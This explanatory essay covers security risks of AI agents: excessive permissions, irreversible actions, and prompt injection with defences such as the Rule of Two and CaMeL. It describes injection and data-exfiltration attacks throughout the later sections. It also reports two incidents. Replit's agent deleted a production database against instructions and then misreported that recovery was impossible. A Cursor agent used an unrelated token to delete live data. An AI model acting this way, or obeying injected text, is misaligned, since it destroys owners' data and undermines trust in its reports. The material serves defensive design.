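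Security advice sometimes links risk to autonomy. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The article also reports that many agents inherit credentials from a person or another system, so an agent may have far more access than its job requires.

This reply depends on how developers build agents, and the section on measuring autonomy covers the data. Even a strong correlation would mainly help someone who knew only a system's rung, since a developer can read the system's list of permissions. Developers can also break the correlation, as Feng and colleagues showed with their example of one agent and five possible user roles.

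Another reply is that errors compound over long chains of actions, as in the earlier calculation for a model that is right 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues treat such calculations as only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make another more likely. They illustrate recovery with a simple model with made-up values. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming an irreversible failure. An agent that never corrects errors has about a 10% chance of completing 100 steps without an irreversible failure. An agent with a 25% chance per step of correcting an error has about a 60% chance.

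Tests of real agents give mixed results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 attempts at tasks by ten models, whose average success rate fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, below the 33% expected if errors were independent. That fits the idea that an agent that makes a mistake tends to continue in the wrong direction. But if errors were independent, the ten-model average on long tasks would be only about 34%, well below the actual 50.5%. This check is rough because the average hides differences between models, but it suggests that errors don't always compound faster than they would if they were independent.

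*APIFlow-Bench* found a large gap in the other direction. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 94.9% of single tasks, which would imply a 35% success rate on chains of 20 if failures were independent, but it completed 72.7% of them. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which doesn't check every intermediate result in a chain. The rest is probably because a model that can handle the early parts of a job can usually handle the later ones. Careful design can extend a chain much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a disk puzzle of more than a million steps, and attributes the result to dividing up the work, detecting errors locally and taking votes.

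Long chains fail more often than short ones in both sets of tests, but a failed task is not necessarily a harmful one. In 169 of the 219 *APIFlow-Bench* failures, the agent left the simulated services in the correct state and only got its final answer wrong. Nearly all of these came from two of the simulated settings, so the proportion may not be typical. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions, but only two, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Compounding errors matter most when many of an agent's steps have side effects, which again depends partly on its tools.

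Defenders also worry that as agents become more autonomous, people will find it harder to intervene before a failure causes harm. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* attributes this warning to the report it summarizes. This is a strong argument against leaving a system unattended, but it applies just as much to the triage pipeline, which nobody watches either.

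The last reply draws on a view reported by Feng and colleagues, that harms from autonomous AI become harder to anticipate as accountability for its actions becomes harder to trace. The failed runs give this some support. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and Wang and colleagues traced the error to an earlier point in 37 of them. They also searched the records of 58 failed runs of one system. In 26 of these, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled these runs had mostly blamed a different agent.

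Fixed steps make this kind of investigation easier, because the investigator knows what should have happened and in what order. If nobody can find the cause of a failure, the developer may not fix it and the harm may happen again, so poor accountability can add to risk over time. But some of the difficulty doesn't depend on who chose the next step. When an agent uses an employee's credentials, the log may show only the employee's name, as it would if a fixed script had used them.

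## Tool permissions: what the system is able to do

An agent that uses an employee's credentials can do much of what the employee can do, even if its developer gave it only two or three tools. To judge the harm it could cause, we need to know its effective permissions, meaning everything it can do with its tools, credentials and network access combined. The developer's list of tools may show only a small part of these.

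### Short tool lists with a long reach

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an application that has to write output to a file. Its developer could give the model a tool that only writes files or one that runs shell commands. Either way the model has one tool, but only the first limits it to writing files.

A broad credential can have a similar effect. OWASP describes a tool meant for reading a database, but whose account can also add, change and delete records. If the tool passes on whatever command the model writes, the model could use it to delete every customer record. In another OWASP example, a tool fetches the current user's documents through an account that can open every user's documents.

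A system's surroundings can also make a broad tool fairly harmless. The sandboxed coder can run any command, but without a network connection or credentials, its commands can change only a disposable machine. If someone connected that machine to the internet, the coder could contact any reachable service and try any password it found in the project's files.

Tools can also do more together than they can separately. If E(T) stands for the effects a system can bring about with a set of tools T, then for any two tools a and b:

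E({a, b}) ⊇ E({a}) ∪ E({b})

A system with two tools can do everything that either tool allows alone, and often something more. For example, a system that can both open confidential contracts and send email can send the contracts to a competitor, which it couldn't do with only one of those tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more, so a reviewer who approves tools one at a time could easily miss a dangerous combination.

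Control-flow autonomy can give an agent wider effective permissions than a workflow with the same tools and credentials. In a workflow, the programmer decides whether the text of a contract ever reaches the step that sends email. In the usual tool loop, every result goes back to the model, which can copy it into any later call. A workflow loses its protection if it passes the contract to an email step and lets the model write the address.

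### Least privilege

Long before language models, security engineers had the principle of least privilege, under which developers give each program only the permissions its job requires. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses, warns that unnecessary privilege "creates new weaknesses or amplifies the consequences of other weaknesses".

For AI systems, OWASP recommends removing tools the job doesn't need, replacing open-ended tools with narrow ones, and limiting the permissions of the account each tool uses. An assistant that recommends products, for example, might only need to read one table of a database. OWASP also recommends that the database check every request against its own rules, so that access doesn't depend on the model's judgment of what it may do. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives similar advice for phone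 apps, where developers have to limit both the model's tools and the Android permissions available to it.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes tool fencing, which limits what a tool can do without removing it. For example, a developer can restrict a search tool to one collection of documents, or make a tool for filling in records reject any entry in a field reserved for people. The tool itself blocks requests outside these limits, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model.

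The main attraction of limiting permissions is that they can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic, as Dave Hayes, a vice president at FusionAuth, points out in an article by ReversingLabs, a software security company. The same article quotes Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, who argues that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it will leave organizations less secure. His argument supports letting a system change its own code if its job includes repairing itself, but it doesn't support giving that system access to unrelated data such as payroll records.

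Least privilege can't remove the permissions that a job requires. An agent that pays invoices has to be able to make payments, although its developer can cap the amount and restrict the recipients. Permissions are harder to choose for open-ended jobs. If a manager asks an agent to find out why sales fell, nobody knows beforehand which records it will need. The developer must either give it some permissions it may never use or accept that it will sometimes get stuck.

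### Permissions and oversight as separate scales

Feng and colleagues, whose five user roles measure oversight autonomy, define "agency" separately as the capacity to form an intention to act and carry it out. They note that a limited set of tools restricts agency. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background and processes many calculations without supervision. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy.

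Even if the calculator agent ran for years, the worst it could do is produce a wrong number. That error could matter a great deal if another program acted on it, but the agent couldn't take that action itself.

Safin and Balta define agency as what a system can perceive and affect, which is close to effective permissions. They divide it into five levels, each of which normally includes the abilities of the levels below it.

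| Level | Type of system | What it can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model only | The text in its prompt, with no tools or retrieval | Summarizes a document that a person pastes in |
| 2 | Internal | Safe local tools, such as sandboxed code | Checks a draft form for missing fields and conflicting dates |
| 3 | Read-only | Outside sources that it can read but not change | Searches a case-law database and writes a memo |
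| 4 | Reversible writes | Outside changes that are cheap to undo | Creates a pending case note that a caseworker can amend |
| 5 | Committed writes | Outside changes that are costly to undo | Submits a filing that only a formal cancellation or appeal can reverse |

The sandboxed coder is at level 2. The triage pipeline's labels and comments are level 4 changes, but its token can alter code that users download, which probably puts it at level 5. This reverses their order on the ladder from workflow to agent. With a token that could only add labels and comments, the pipeline would be at level 4.

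The scale is useful but coarse. A system that can submit one kind of form and a system that can rewrite every record in a national register could both be at level 5. Safin and Balta also count a new tool as raising agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish for the task at hand. That suits a designer who wants to know what a system can usefully do, but it can hide a danger. If the task is to summarize email, a tool for sending email wouldn't count as raising agency, even though it greatly expands what an outsider could make the system do. Safin and Balta advise developers to remove tools that the task doesn't need, but a developer who looked only at the level might not notice such tools.

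### Why less supervision may call for fewer permissions

Safin and Balta plot agency against oversight autonomy, adapting Feng and colleagues' five roles for the oversight axis. They describe four designs in different parts of the plot.

| Design | Agency | Oversight autonomy | Illustration | Safin and Balta's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Low | Low | A person pastes in a text and carries the summary to another system by hand | Too laborious to be worth much |
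| Supertool | High | Low | The system updates a record or sends a formal notice when a person triggers that step | Highly viable, because a person directs powerful tools |
| Autonomous monitor | Read-only | High | The system scans new legislation continuously and posts briefings to an internal dashboard | Viable even under strict rules, because it can't alter official records |
| Transformative agent | High | High | The system completes a whole procurement process while a person watches | The most valuable in theory and the hardest to deploy |

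Safin and Balta argue that the two axes are coupled. A human reviewer catches some of a system's mistakes, so closer review leaves room for more powerful tools. Without a reviewer, the designer should restrict the system to what the model can handle reliably on its own. They add that the EU's AI Act strengthens the coupling by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems.

A simple formula shows how the trade-off could work. Suppose a system takes n actions a day and makes a mistake in a fraction e of them. A reviewer catches a fraction c of the mistakes in time, and each of the others costs L on average. Then:

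average daily loss = n × e × (1 − c) × L

If a system takes 1,000 actions a day with a 1% error rate, and a reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes, one mistake a day gets through. An owner who can tolerate losing $100 a day can therefore accept an average cost of $100 per mistake. Without the reviewer, ten mistakes a day get through, and the average cost has to fall to $10. The owner might lower it by removing the tools that can do the most expensive damage. A model with a 0.1% error rate would bring the limit back to $100 without a reviewer. Safin and Balta similarly expect stronger models to make more combinations of agency and autonomy viable.

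The figures are invented, and the formula covers only accidental mistakes. Someone who took control of the system would choose the most damaging action available, so low average harm from mistakes would give little reassurance about deliberate misuse.

Safin and Balta draw curves through designs they consider equally viable, but the curves are sketched, not measured. They assume no formal relationship between the axes and say that applying the curves to real deployments needs further empirical work. In one of their two worked examples from the public sector, a system sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible unit. The designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but left that step out of the production system as the classifier became more accurate. An expert now reviews only the items on which the classifier has low confidence. This fits the idea that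 a more reliable system needs less supervision, but Safin and Balta give no error rates for the example, and it can't show how steep the trade-off is.

The coupling claim is also design advice, which developers may ignore. If they followed it, systems with little human oversight would tend to have fewer permissions, whereas defenders of the ladder suggest that autonomy and permissions usually grow together.

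### OWASP's three causes of excessive agency

"Excessive agency" is OWASP's name for the weakness that lets a model's bad output turn into a damaging action. In August 2026 OWASP published a new edition of its ten main risks for LLM applications, in which excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the entry covers systems with more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide for security testers, gives an example of each:

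- Excessive functionality: a tool for reading documents can also delete them.
- Excessive permissions: a feature for reading data logs in with an overly powerful account, like the database tool above.
- Excessive autonomy: the system takes an irreversible action without a person's approval.

Functionality is what a tool can request, and permissions are what the service behind it will allow. A narrow limit on either would stop an unwanted deletion. Excess in either violates least privilege, and MITRE's catalog lists "excessive agency" as another term for unnecessary privilege. The catalog mentions functionality and permissions there, but not autonomy.

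OWASP's example of excessive autonomy is about oversight, because the missing safeguard is a person's approval. None of the three causes depends on whether code or the model chooses the next step. A fixed pipeline can therefore have excessive agency, and the triage pipeline does because of its token. The sandboxed coder has very little, even though it chooses all its own steps.

The new ranking rests mostly on expert opinion. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a community vote counted for three-quarters of it and incident data for one-quarter. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. In the announcement by OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, says that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. This agreement is better evidence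 than a vote alone, but a count of incidents can't show how often systems with broad permissions cause harm, because it leaves out the systems that ran without trouble.

The 2025 edition gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's incoming email with a plugin that can also send messages. An attacker's email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it. OWASP suggests using a plugin that can only read email, logging in with a read-only credential, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

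### When read-only access can leak secrets

If the developer switches to the read-only plugin and credential, the assistant is at level 3 on Safin and Balta's scale. They regard the risk of a consequential wrong action as minimal when access is read-only, which is reasonable if the worry is that the system will damage records. But the assistant can still read every message in the mailbox, so the mailbox's owner also has to worry about where that information could go.

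If the assistant can also open web pages, it can send information out. To fetch a page, a program sends the page's address to a server, and an address can contain almost any text. A model could request a page from an attacker's site and put a password from the mailbox at the end of the address. The attacker would find the password in the server's log, although the assistant had only "read" a page and changed no records. Safin and Balta's level 3 includes both the web and repositories of documents, so a system at that level can have both secret data and a way to leak it.

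Taking away the web tool might not be enough. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition warns about display software that automatically loads outside resources mentioned in a model's output. If the user's mail program loads images this way, the model could include an image address that contains the password, and the mail program would send the password when it loaded the image. Even a level 1 system, which has no tools, could leak anything in its prompt this way, so a developer who checked only the tool list would miss the risk.

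Read-only access therefore counts as a low permission only if disclosure would do little harm, or if nothing connects the system to people who shouldn't see the data. According to HackerDNA, OWASP's 2026 edition recommends checking for what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three closes the most serious attack route.

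Data can leak without an attacker. Safin and Balta's autonomous monitor posts its briefings to an internal dashboard, which is a small write action. The posts are harmless when they summarize public legislation, but if the monitor read personnel files instead, the dashboard could show them to everyone in the organization.

Safin and Balta place the document-sorting system's outgoing email at level 4, among the reversible writes, partly because recipients can correct mistakes. That reasoning holds if a document goes to the wrong unit and someone there forwards it. But if the system emailed a confidential file to a stranger, the stranger could keep a copy even after the organization asked for it back.

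## Reversibility: which effects can be undone

Nobody can take back a confidential file that has reached a stranger, but people can repair many other side effects. How well they can do so depends on three questions:

- Is there a technical undo, such as a backup or a cancel button?
- What does the undo cost in money, time and other people's work?
- Will anyone notice the error before the undo expires?

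An effect is permanent if it can't be undone or if nobody notices it in time to undo it. It is almost permanent if undoing it is very expensive, because the owner may prefer to live with the damage.

Noticing can matter more than the quality of the undo. Suppose that restoring some wrongly deleted records costs $200 within a week, and that losing them for good costs $50,000. If q is the chance that someone notices within the week, then:

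average cost of a wrong deletion = q × $200 + (1 − q) × $50,000

The average is $698 if q is 99%, but $10,160 if q is 80%, although the backup is the same in both cases.

Safin and Balta argue that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and its tools, not on who authorized it. A deletion without a backup is permanent whether a manager approved it or a script ran it at night. Approval makes a bad deletion less likely, but it doesn't make recovery any easier.

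Their account covers what a tool does and how hard rollback is in practice. Whether anyone notices an error depends partly on oversight. Someone who never approves actions but reads the log every morning can still reduce the harm, provided the actions can be undone for more than a day.

### From an edited draft to a leaked secret

| Effect | Available undo | Likely cost | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
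| Edited draft | Return to the previous version | Seconds of work | When someone sends the draft or relies on it |
| Changed database row with a backup | Copy the old value back, or restore the whole database | Minutes, or the loss of later changes | When the last clean backup expires |
| Sent email | Usually only a correction | Another message, and perhaps an apology | When the recipient acts on it |
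| Payment | A refund or a bank reversal | Fees and delay, or the full amount | When the recipient refuses or has moved the money |
| Published software package | Withdraw it and release a clean version | Repairs by everyone who installed it | For each user, when the package runs |
| Leaked secret | None | Not applicable | When someone reads it |

Restoring a backup to correct one row can erase newer data. Replit, a company whose AI agent builds apps from plain-language requests, lets customers return a live database to any second in the past seven days by default. Replit warns that this replaces all the live data, and that the owner can go back further afterward "but not forward". An owner who restored Monday's data on Friday to correct one row could lose every order placed in between. Copying the row from an old version would be better. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, can open a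 past state as a separate branch without changing the live one.

Backups also expire. Railway, a cloud hosting company, keeps daily backups for six days and weekly backups for 27 days. If a customer who uses both schedules doesn't notice an error for ten days, every remaining daily backup contains it. The newest clean copy is a weekly backup between 10 and 17 days old, and a full restore would discard all changes made since then.

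Whether an email or payment can be undone depends as much on its details as on the tool. A supplier who is paid twice will probably return the extra payment, but a fraudster will keep the money. Safin and Balta class payments as hard to undo, which is a sensible default for a tool that can pay anyone.

If an attacker used the triage pipeline's token to change the project's code, the maintainers could restore the old version from the repository's history within minutes. But they couldn't remove the copies that users had already downloaded, or take back the passwords that the altered program had stolen from those users' machines.

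Restoring data can't undo a leak, because the original record is still intact. If the leaked secret is a key, the owner can replace it so that the old one no longer works. But an attacker who has already used the key to copy customer files still has them. Some secrets, such as a patient's diagnosis, can't be replaced.

"Read-only" and "reversible" are therefore different properties. A system that edits drafts all day may do nothing permanent, while an assistant with read-only access can disclose a password through a web address, as described earlier, and nobody can undo the disclosure. Safin and Balta rank read-only access below reversible writes, but that order can be backwards for a system that handles secrets.

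### The Replit incident

In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had been building an app with the agent for nine days and had told it to stop making changes. SaaStr reported that the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles, and that the agent could reach live data because previews, development and production shared one database.

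According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin's screenshots show that the agent wrote that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. The model generated this explanation when asked about its behavior, so it is weak evidence of why it ran the command.

The Replit agent's statements about recovery were wrong. Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his later post: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes.

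SaaStr calls the agent's answer deception, but ignorance could also explain it. According to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore, and that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents. The agent also seems to have exaggerated the damage. Fortune (2025) quotes it as saying it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been working with it for only nine days.

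The accounts agree that Lemkin got his data back. Fortune says he recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. None of the accounts reports that any records stayed lost.

How much time Lemkin lost is less certain. heise reports that the app was a demo containing real data, and that he lost around 100 hours of work. SaaStr mentions more than 100 hours only as the time he had spent before the deletion.

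Lemkin posted about the successful rollback within about a day of posting about the deletion, well inside the seven days of history that Neon typically kept. The greater danger was that he would believe the agent and not try a rollback. SaaStr says the false information nearly prevented the recovery, and Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged it. Before anything goes wrong, the owner of a system should learn how to undo its actions from a source other than the system itself.

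### One deletion by two routes

A deletion in April 2026 had a worse outcome at first. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane says the agent was working on a test version when it found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database in nine seconds. He had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data.

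PocketOS kept its database on Railway, in a storage unit called a volume. When someone deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard, the company kept the data for 48 hours. Railway's API, the interface for programs, deleted the volume immediately and offered no undo. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the agent got the same response from the API as an automated deployment job would have. The difference between the dashboard and the API fits Safin and Balta's view that reversibility depends on the action and its tools.

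Railway also stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so the deletion removed them too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were, so Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payments, calendars and emails. The restored database was missing some newer customers who were still in the billing system.

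Railway recovered the data within about three days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The recovery couldn't undo Saturday's disruption to the rental companies. Someone may also have had to merge the recovered records with bookings made in the old copy after the deletion.

### How designers make actions reversible

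Safin and Balta recommend write staging, in which a system first creates a draft or pending record and a separate step makes it official. Until then, anyone with access can discard a mistake without touching the official record. If the record system has no drafts, a developer can build a holding area outside it, where a person triggers the final step. This takes longer, and staging helps little if code makes every draft official a second later, because nobody has time to notice an error.

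Delaying a deletion gives people time to reverse it. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour hold to volumes deleted through its API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the change protects against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". In October 2025, Replit added a seven-day retention period for deleted databases (Replit, 2025).

Keeping deleted data has drawbacks. In *Soft Deletion Probably Isn't Worth It*, Willison summarizes the developer Brandur's argument that marking records as deleted, instead of removing them, adds complexity and risk to other database queries. Brandur prefers to move deleted records to a separate table, where people can recover them by hand and the owner can easily remove them when they expire. A long delay before permanent removal is also a poor fit when the purpose of a deletion is to get rid of private information.

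Snapshots save a system's state at one moment so that its owner can restore it later. They protect against an action only if that action can't destroy them too, as the loss of the PocketOS backups showed. Replit's customers can switch off the continuous history of a production database, so a developer should not give an agent access to that setting.

Replit also responded to Lemkin's case by separating development databases from production ones and restricting its agent to the development database by default. This makes a repeat less likely but complicates recovery, because rolling back an app's code no longer affects its production data. An owner who wants to return both to the same point in time has to restore each separately.

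A disposable environment makes damage inside it easy to undo. If the sandboxed coder ruins every file on its machine, the programmer can discard the machine and lose only that run's work. Cognition uses a similar design for its commercial coding agent, Devin, which runs in virtual machines (simulated computers). It built its own system for them partly so that it could copy them and roll them back quickly. Discarding or rolling back a machine can't retrieve an email or a password that has already left it.

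These measures work regardless of who chose the action. The triage pipeline could hold its comments for an hour before posting them, and so could an agent that wrote comments. In both cases the owner would have an hour to catch a mistake, and the system's place on the ladder would not change.

### What autonomy adds

Control-flow autonomy can still make errors harder to undo. An agent that chooses its own method may choose one that can't be reversed, as the agent at PocketOS did. A workflow that used only the dashboard's delayed deletion would have kept using it until a programmer changed the code. The developer can remove this difference by withholding credentials for the irreversible method from the agent.

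A fast loop can also take many reversible steps that together take a lot of work to undo. Railway observes that agents "move faster than humans, take more turns". Suppose an agent spends a night tidying a sales database and makes 6,000 changes, merging duplicate customers, correcting addresses and moving accounts between salespeople. If each change took two minutes to reverse by hand, reversing them all would take 200 hours.

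By the time someone notices that the agent has merged the records of different people with the same surname, staff have entered 500 new orders. Restoring the previous day's snapshot would fix the customer records quickly, but it would lose the orders and the agent's useful corrections. Reversing only the bad merges would keep both, but someone would first have to find those merges, and some of the new orders might be attached to the wrong customer.

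A workflow could make 6,000 bad changes as quickly as an agent, but the workflow's changes may be easier to undo. A workflow tends to repeat the same mistake, so if it has recorded the old values, its owner can often write one script to reverse all the changes. An agent's changes may follow no single rule, so someone may have to read its log and judge them one at a time.

A limit on unreviewed changes would contain the damage in both designs. If the system had to stop for a check after every 200 changes, someone would have to reverse at most 200 changes by hand after a failed check, which would take less than seven hours. The check would need to be good enough to catch the bad merges, and the reviewer would have to look at 30 batches to get through the night's work.

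## Untrusted input: who can steer the system

A review after every 200 changes is good at catching accidents but less good at catching deliberate changes, because someone acting on purpose can make a change look ordinary and may need to make only one. If a language model in the system reads text from strangers, a stranger may be able to choose what the system does without stealing a password or breaking in.

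### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

The standard fix for injection attacks on databases is to send the command separately from the values it works on, such as a customer's name, so the database engine never treats a value as a command, whatever the value contains.

A language model has no such separation. The orchestration code joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model predicts the next token. David C notes that nothing inside the model marks one token as an instruction and another as data. Developers can label where a document begins and ends, which makes attacks harder, but the labels are also just text in the same sequence.

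Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people value models for following instructions in ordinary language, but that models will follow such instructions from any source. Some jobs require a model to take some direction from outsiders, such as replying to an email with whatever information the sender wants.

Developers can also train models to prioritize the user's instructions, or scan incoming text for attacks. These measures lower the chance that any one attack works. Willison is unimpressed by products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If an attacker makes 50 independent attempts against such a filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With a filter that catches 99%, it is still 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will do better than this. However, failed tool calls can reveal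 an attack while the attacker is still refining it, so David C advises owners to log them.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix the problem in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks owners can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

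In the triage pipeline, the stranger who files a bug report never sees the token. But if the report leads the pipeline to issue a harmful command, the code server accepts the valid token and makes the change. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for.

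David C suggests judging the worst case as if the attacker had direct access to the system's tools. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger can file a bug report and comment on it but can't change the project's code, so the pipeline shouldn't be able to change the code while it handles the report.

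This rule is stricter than least privilege. If the pipeline's job included correcting typos in the code, least privilege would let it edit files, but the rule would withdraw that permission whenever the pipeline read a stranger's text. Applied literally, the rule would also make many assistants useless. An email assistant that had read one message from a stranger could no longer open its owner's calendar.

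### Control flow and data flow

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity prevents untrusted text from changing which operations a system may run, their order or the conditions under which they run. Data-flow security prevents it from manipulating the arguments of those operations or the values that determine which branch the system takes.

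A fixed pipeline gets control-flow integrity from its design. Nothing in a bug report can add a step to the triage pipeline, because the programmer wrote the sequence of steps before the report existed. An ordinary tool loop lacks this protection, because every result goes back to the model before the model chooses its next tool.

But fixing the order of an assistant's actions doesn't protect the arguments passed to them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reads today's calendar and emails the schedule to the user's boss. The assistant fixes both steps and the boss's address before it opens the calendar. Someone who plants text in a calendar entry can't add a second email or redirect the first, but can change what the boss reads. In another example, an assistant commits to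 two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Hidden text could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The protection from a fixed order therefore depends on what the remaining arguments can do. If the only free argument is the text of a message to a known person, an outsider can mislead that person. If it is the recipient, an outsider can have the message sent to themselves. If it is a command, an outsider can do whatever the machine and its credentials allow, and attackers have attacked real pipelines this way.

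Branches fall between the two kinds of protection. An outsider whose message goes to a router can't add a branch but may be able to choose one. This is dangerous with the router described earlier, because the outsider could choose the branch that deletes the customer's account instead of the one that sends a help page.

### Two rules of thumb

Willison warns that users can accidentally assemble his lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) when they connect tools from different makers. A tool that reads email supplies the first two parts by itself, because a mailbox holds private messages and anyone who knows the address can write to it.

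The trifecta is about stolen data, so it can miss other harms. The triage pipeline may have no private data at all, since the project's code is public, but a stranger could still use its token to alter that code. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the list to three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
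- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these three in a session, the period during which a model keeps the same context. If an agent needs all three, its actions should be approved by a person or subject to some other reliable check.

The triage pipeline has all three properties and no one approves its actions, so it breaks the rule. The sandboxed coder has at most one of the properties. Its project files may contain text written by outsiders, but it has no credentials and can't change or contact anything outside its machine.

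Neither Willison nor Meta considers who decides the next step. Meta accepts an agent that writes and runs code across a company's internal infrastructure with few human interventions, because it reads only data from trusted authors. It also accepts one that searches the web and changes its plan as it goes, in a browser with no access to private accounts. Both would be high on any ladder, while a fixed workflow with all three properties would be near the bottom and still need supervision.

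Counting properties can overstate the danger of a workflow, though. Suppose one step files strangers' emails and another sends the payroll to the company's accountant. If no text passes from the first step to the second, a stranger can't reach the payroll. Meta partly allows for this by counting properties per session. It also treats an assistant that can write only to trusted recipients as lacking the third property.

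The Rule of Two doesn't distinguish reversible changes from irreversible ones. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it can fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection. They propose more limited designs, all based on the principle that once a model has taken in untrusted text, the system should make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action.

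| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result | Pick a listed action, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
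| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text; another reads that text but has no tools | Change the values the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a whole program before any outside data arrives | Change the values that pass through the program |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the earlier step, such as a database query |

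The map-reduce pattern limits the harm a hostile file can do by restricting the output of the model call that reads it. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate model call reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who hides instructions in a file can get that file sent to accounting, as they could with a fake invoice, but can't make the assistant send anything else.

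All of these protections make the system somewhat less flexible. An assistant that commits to its commands in advance will struggle if the right second command depends on the result of the first. An agent that answers questions from a database can no longer look at the results and decide to run another query. For email and calendar work, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss of flexibility, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes.

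### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the best-known attempt to protect both control flow and data flow. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes a flaw that the CaMeL team found in Willison's design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document at the address given in the meeting notes. The planning model writes a sensible plan without seeing the notes. The second model reads the notes to find the address, and anyone who can edit them may be able to make it return a different one. The assistant would then send the document to the wrong person while following its plan exactly.

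CaMeL deals with this in four steps:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter calls the second model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of which values come from which others.
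4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tags on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

In Bob's case, the address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes. If a policy allows email only to trusted recipients, the system would block the message or ask the user to confirm it.

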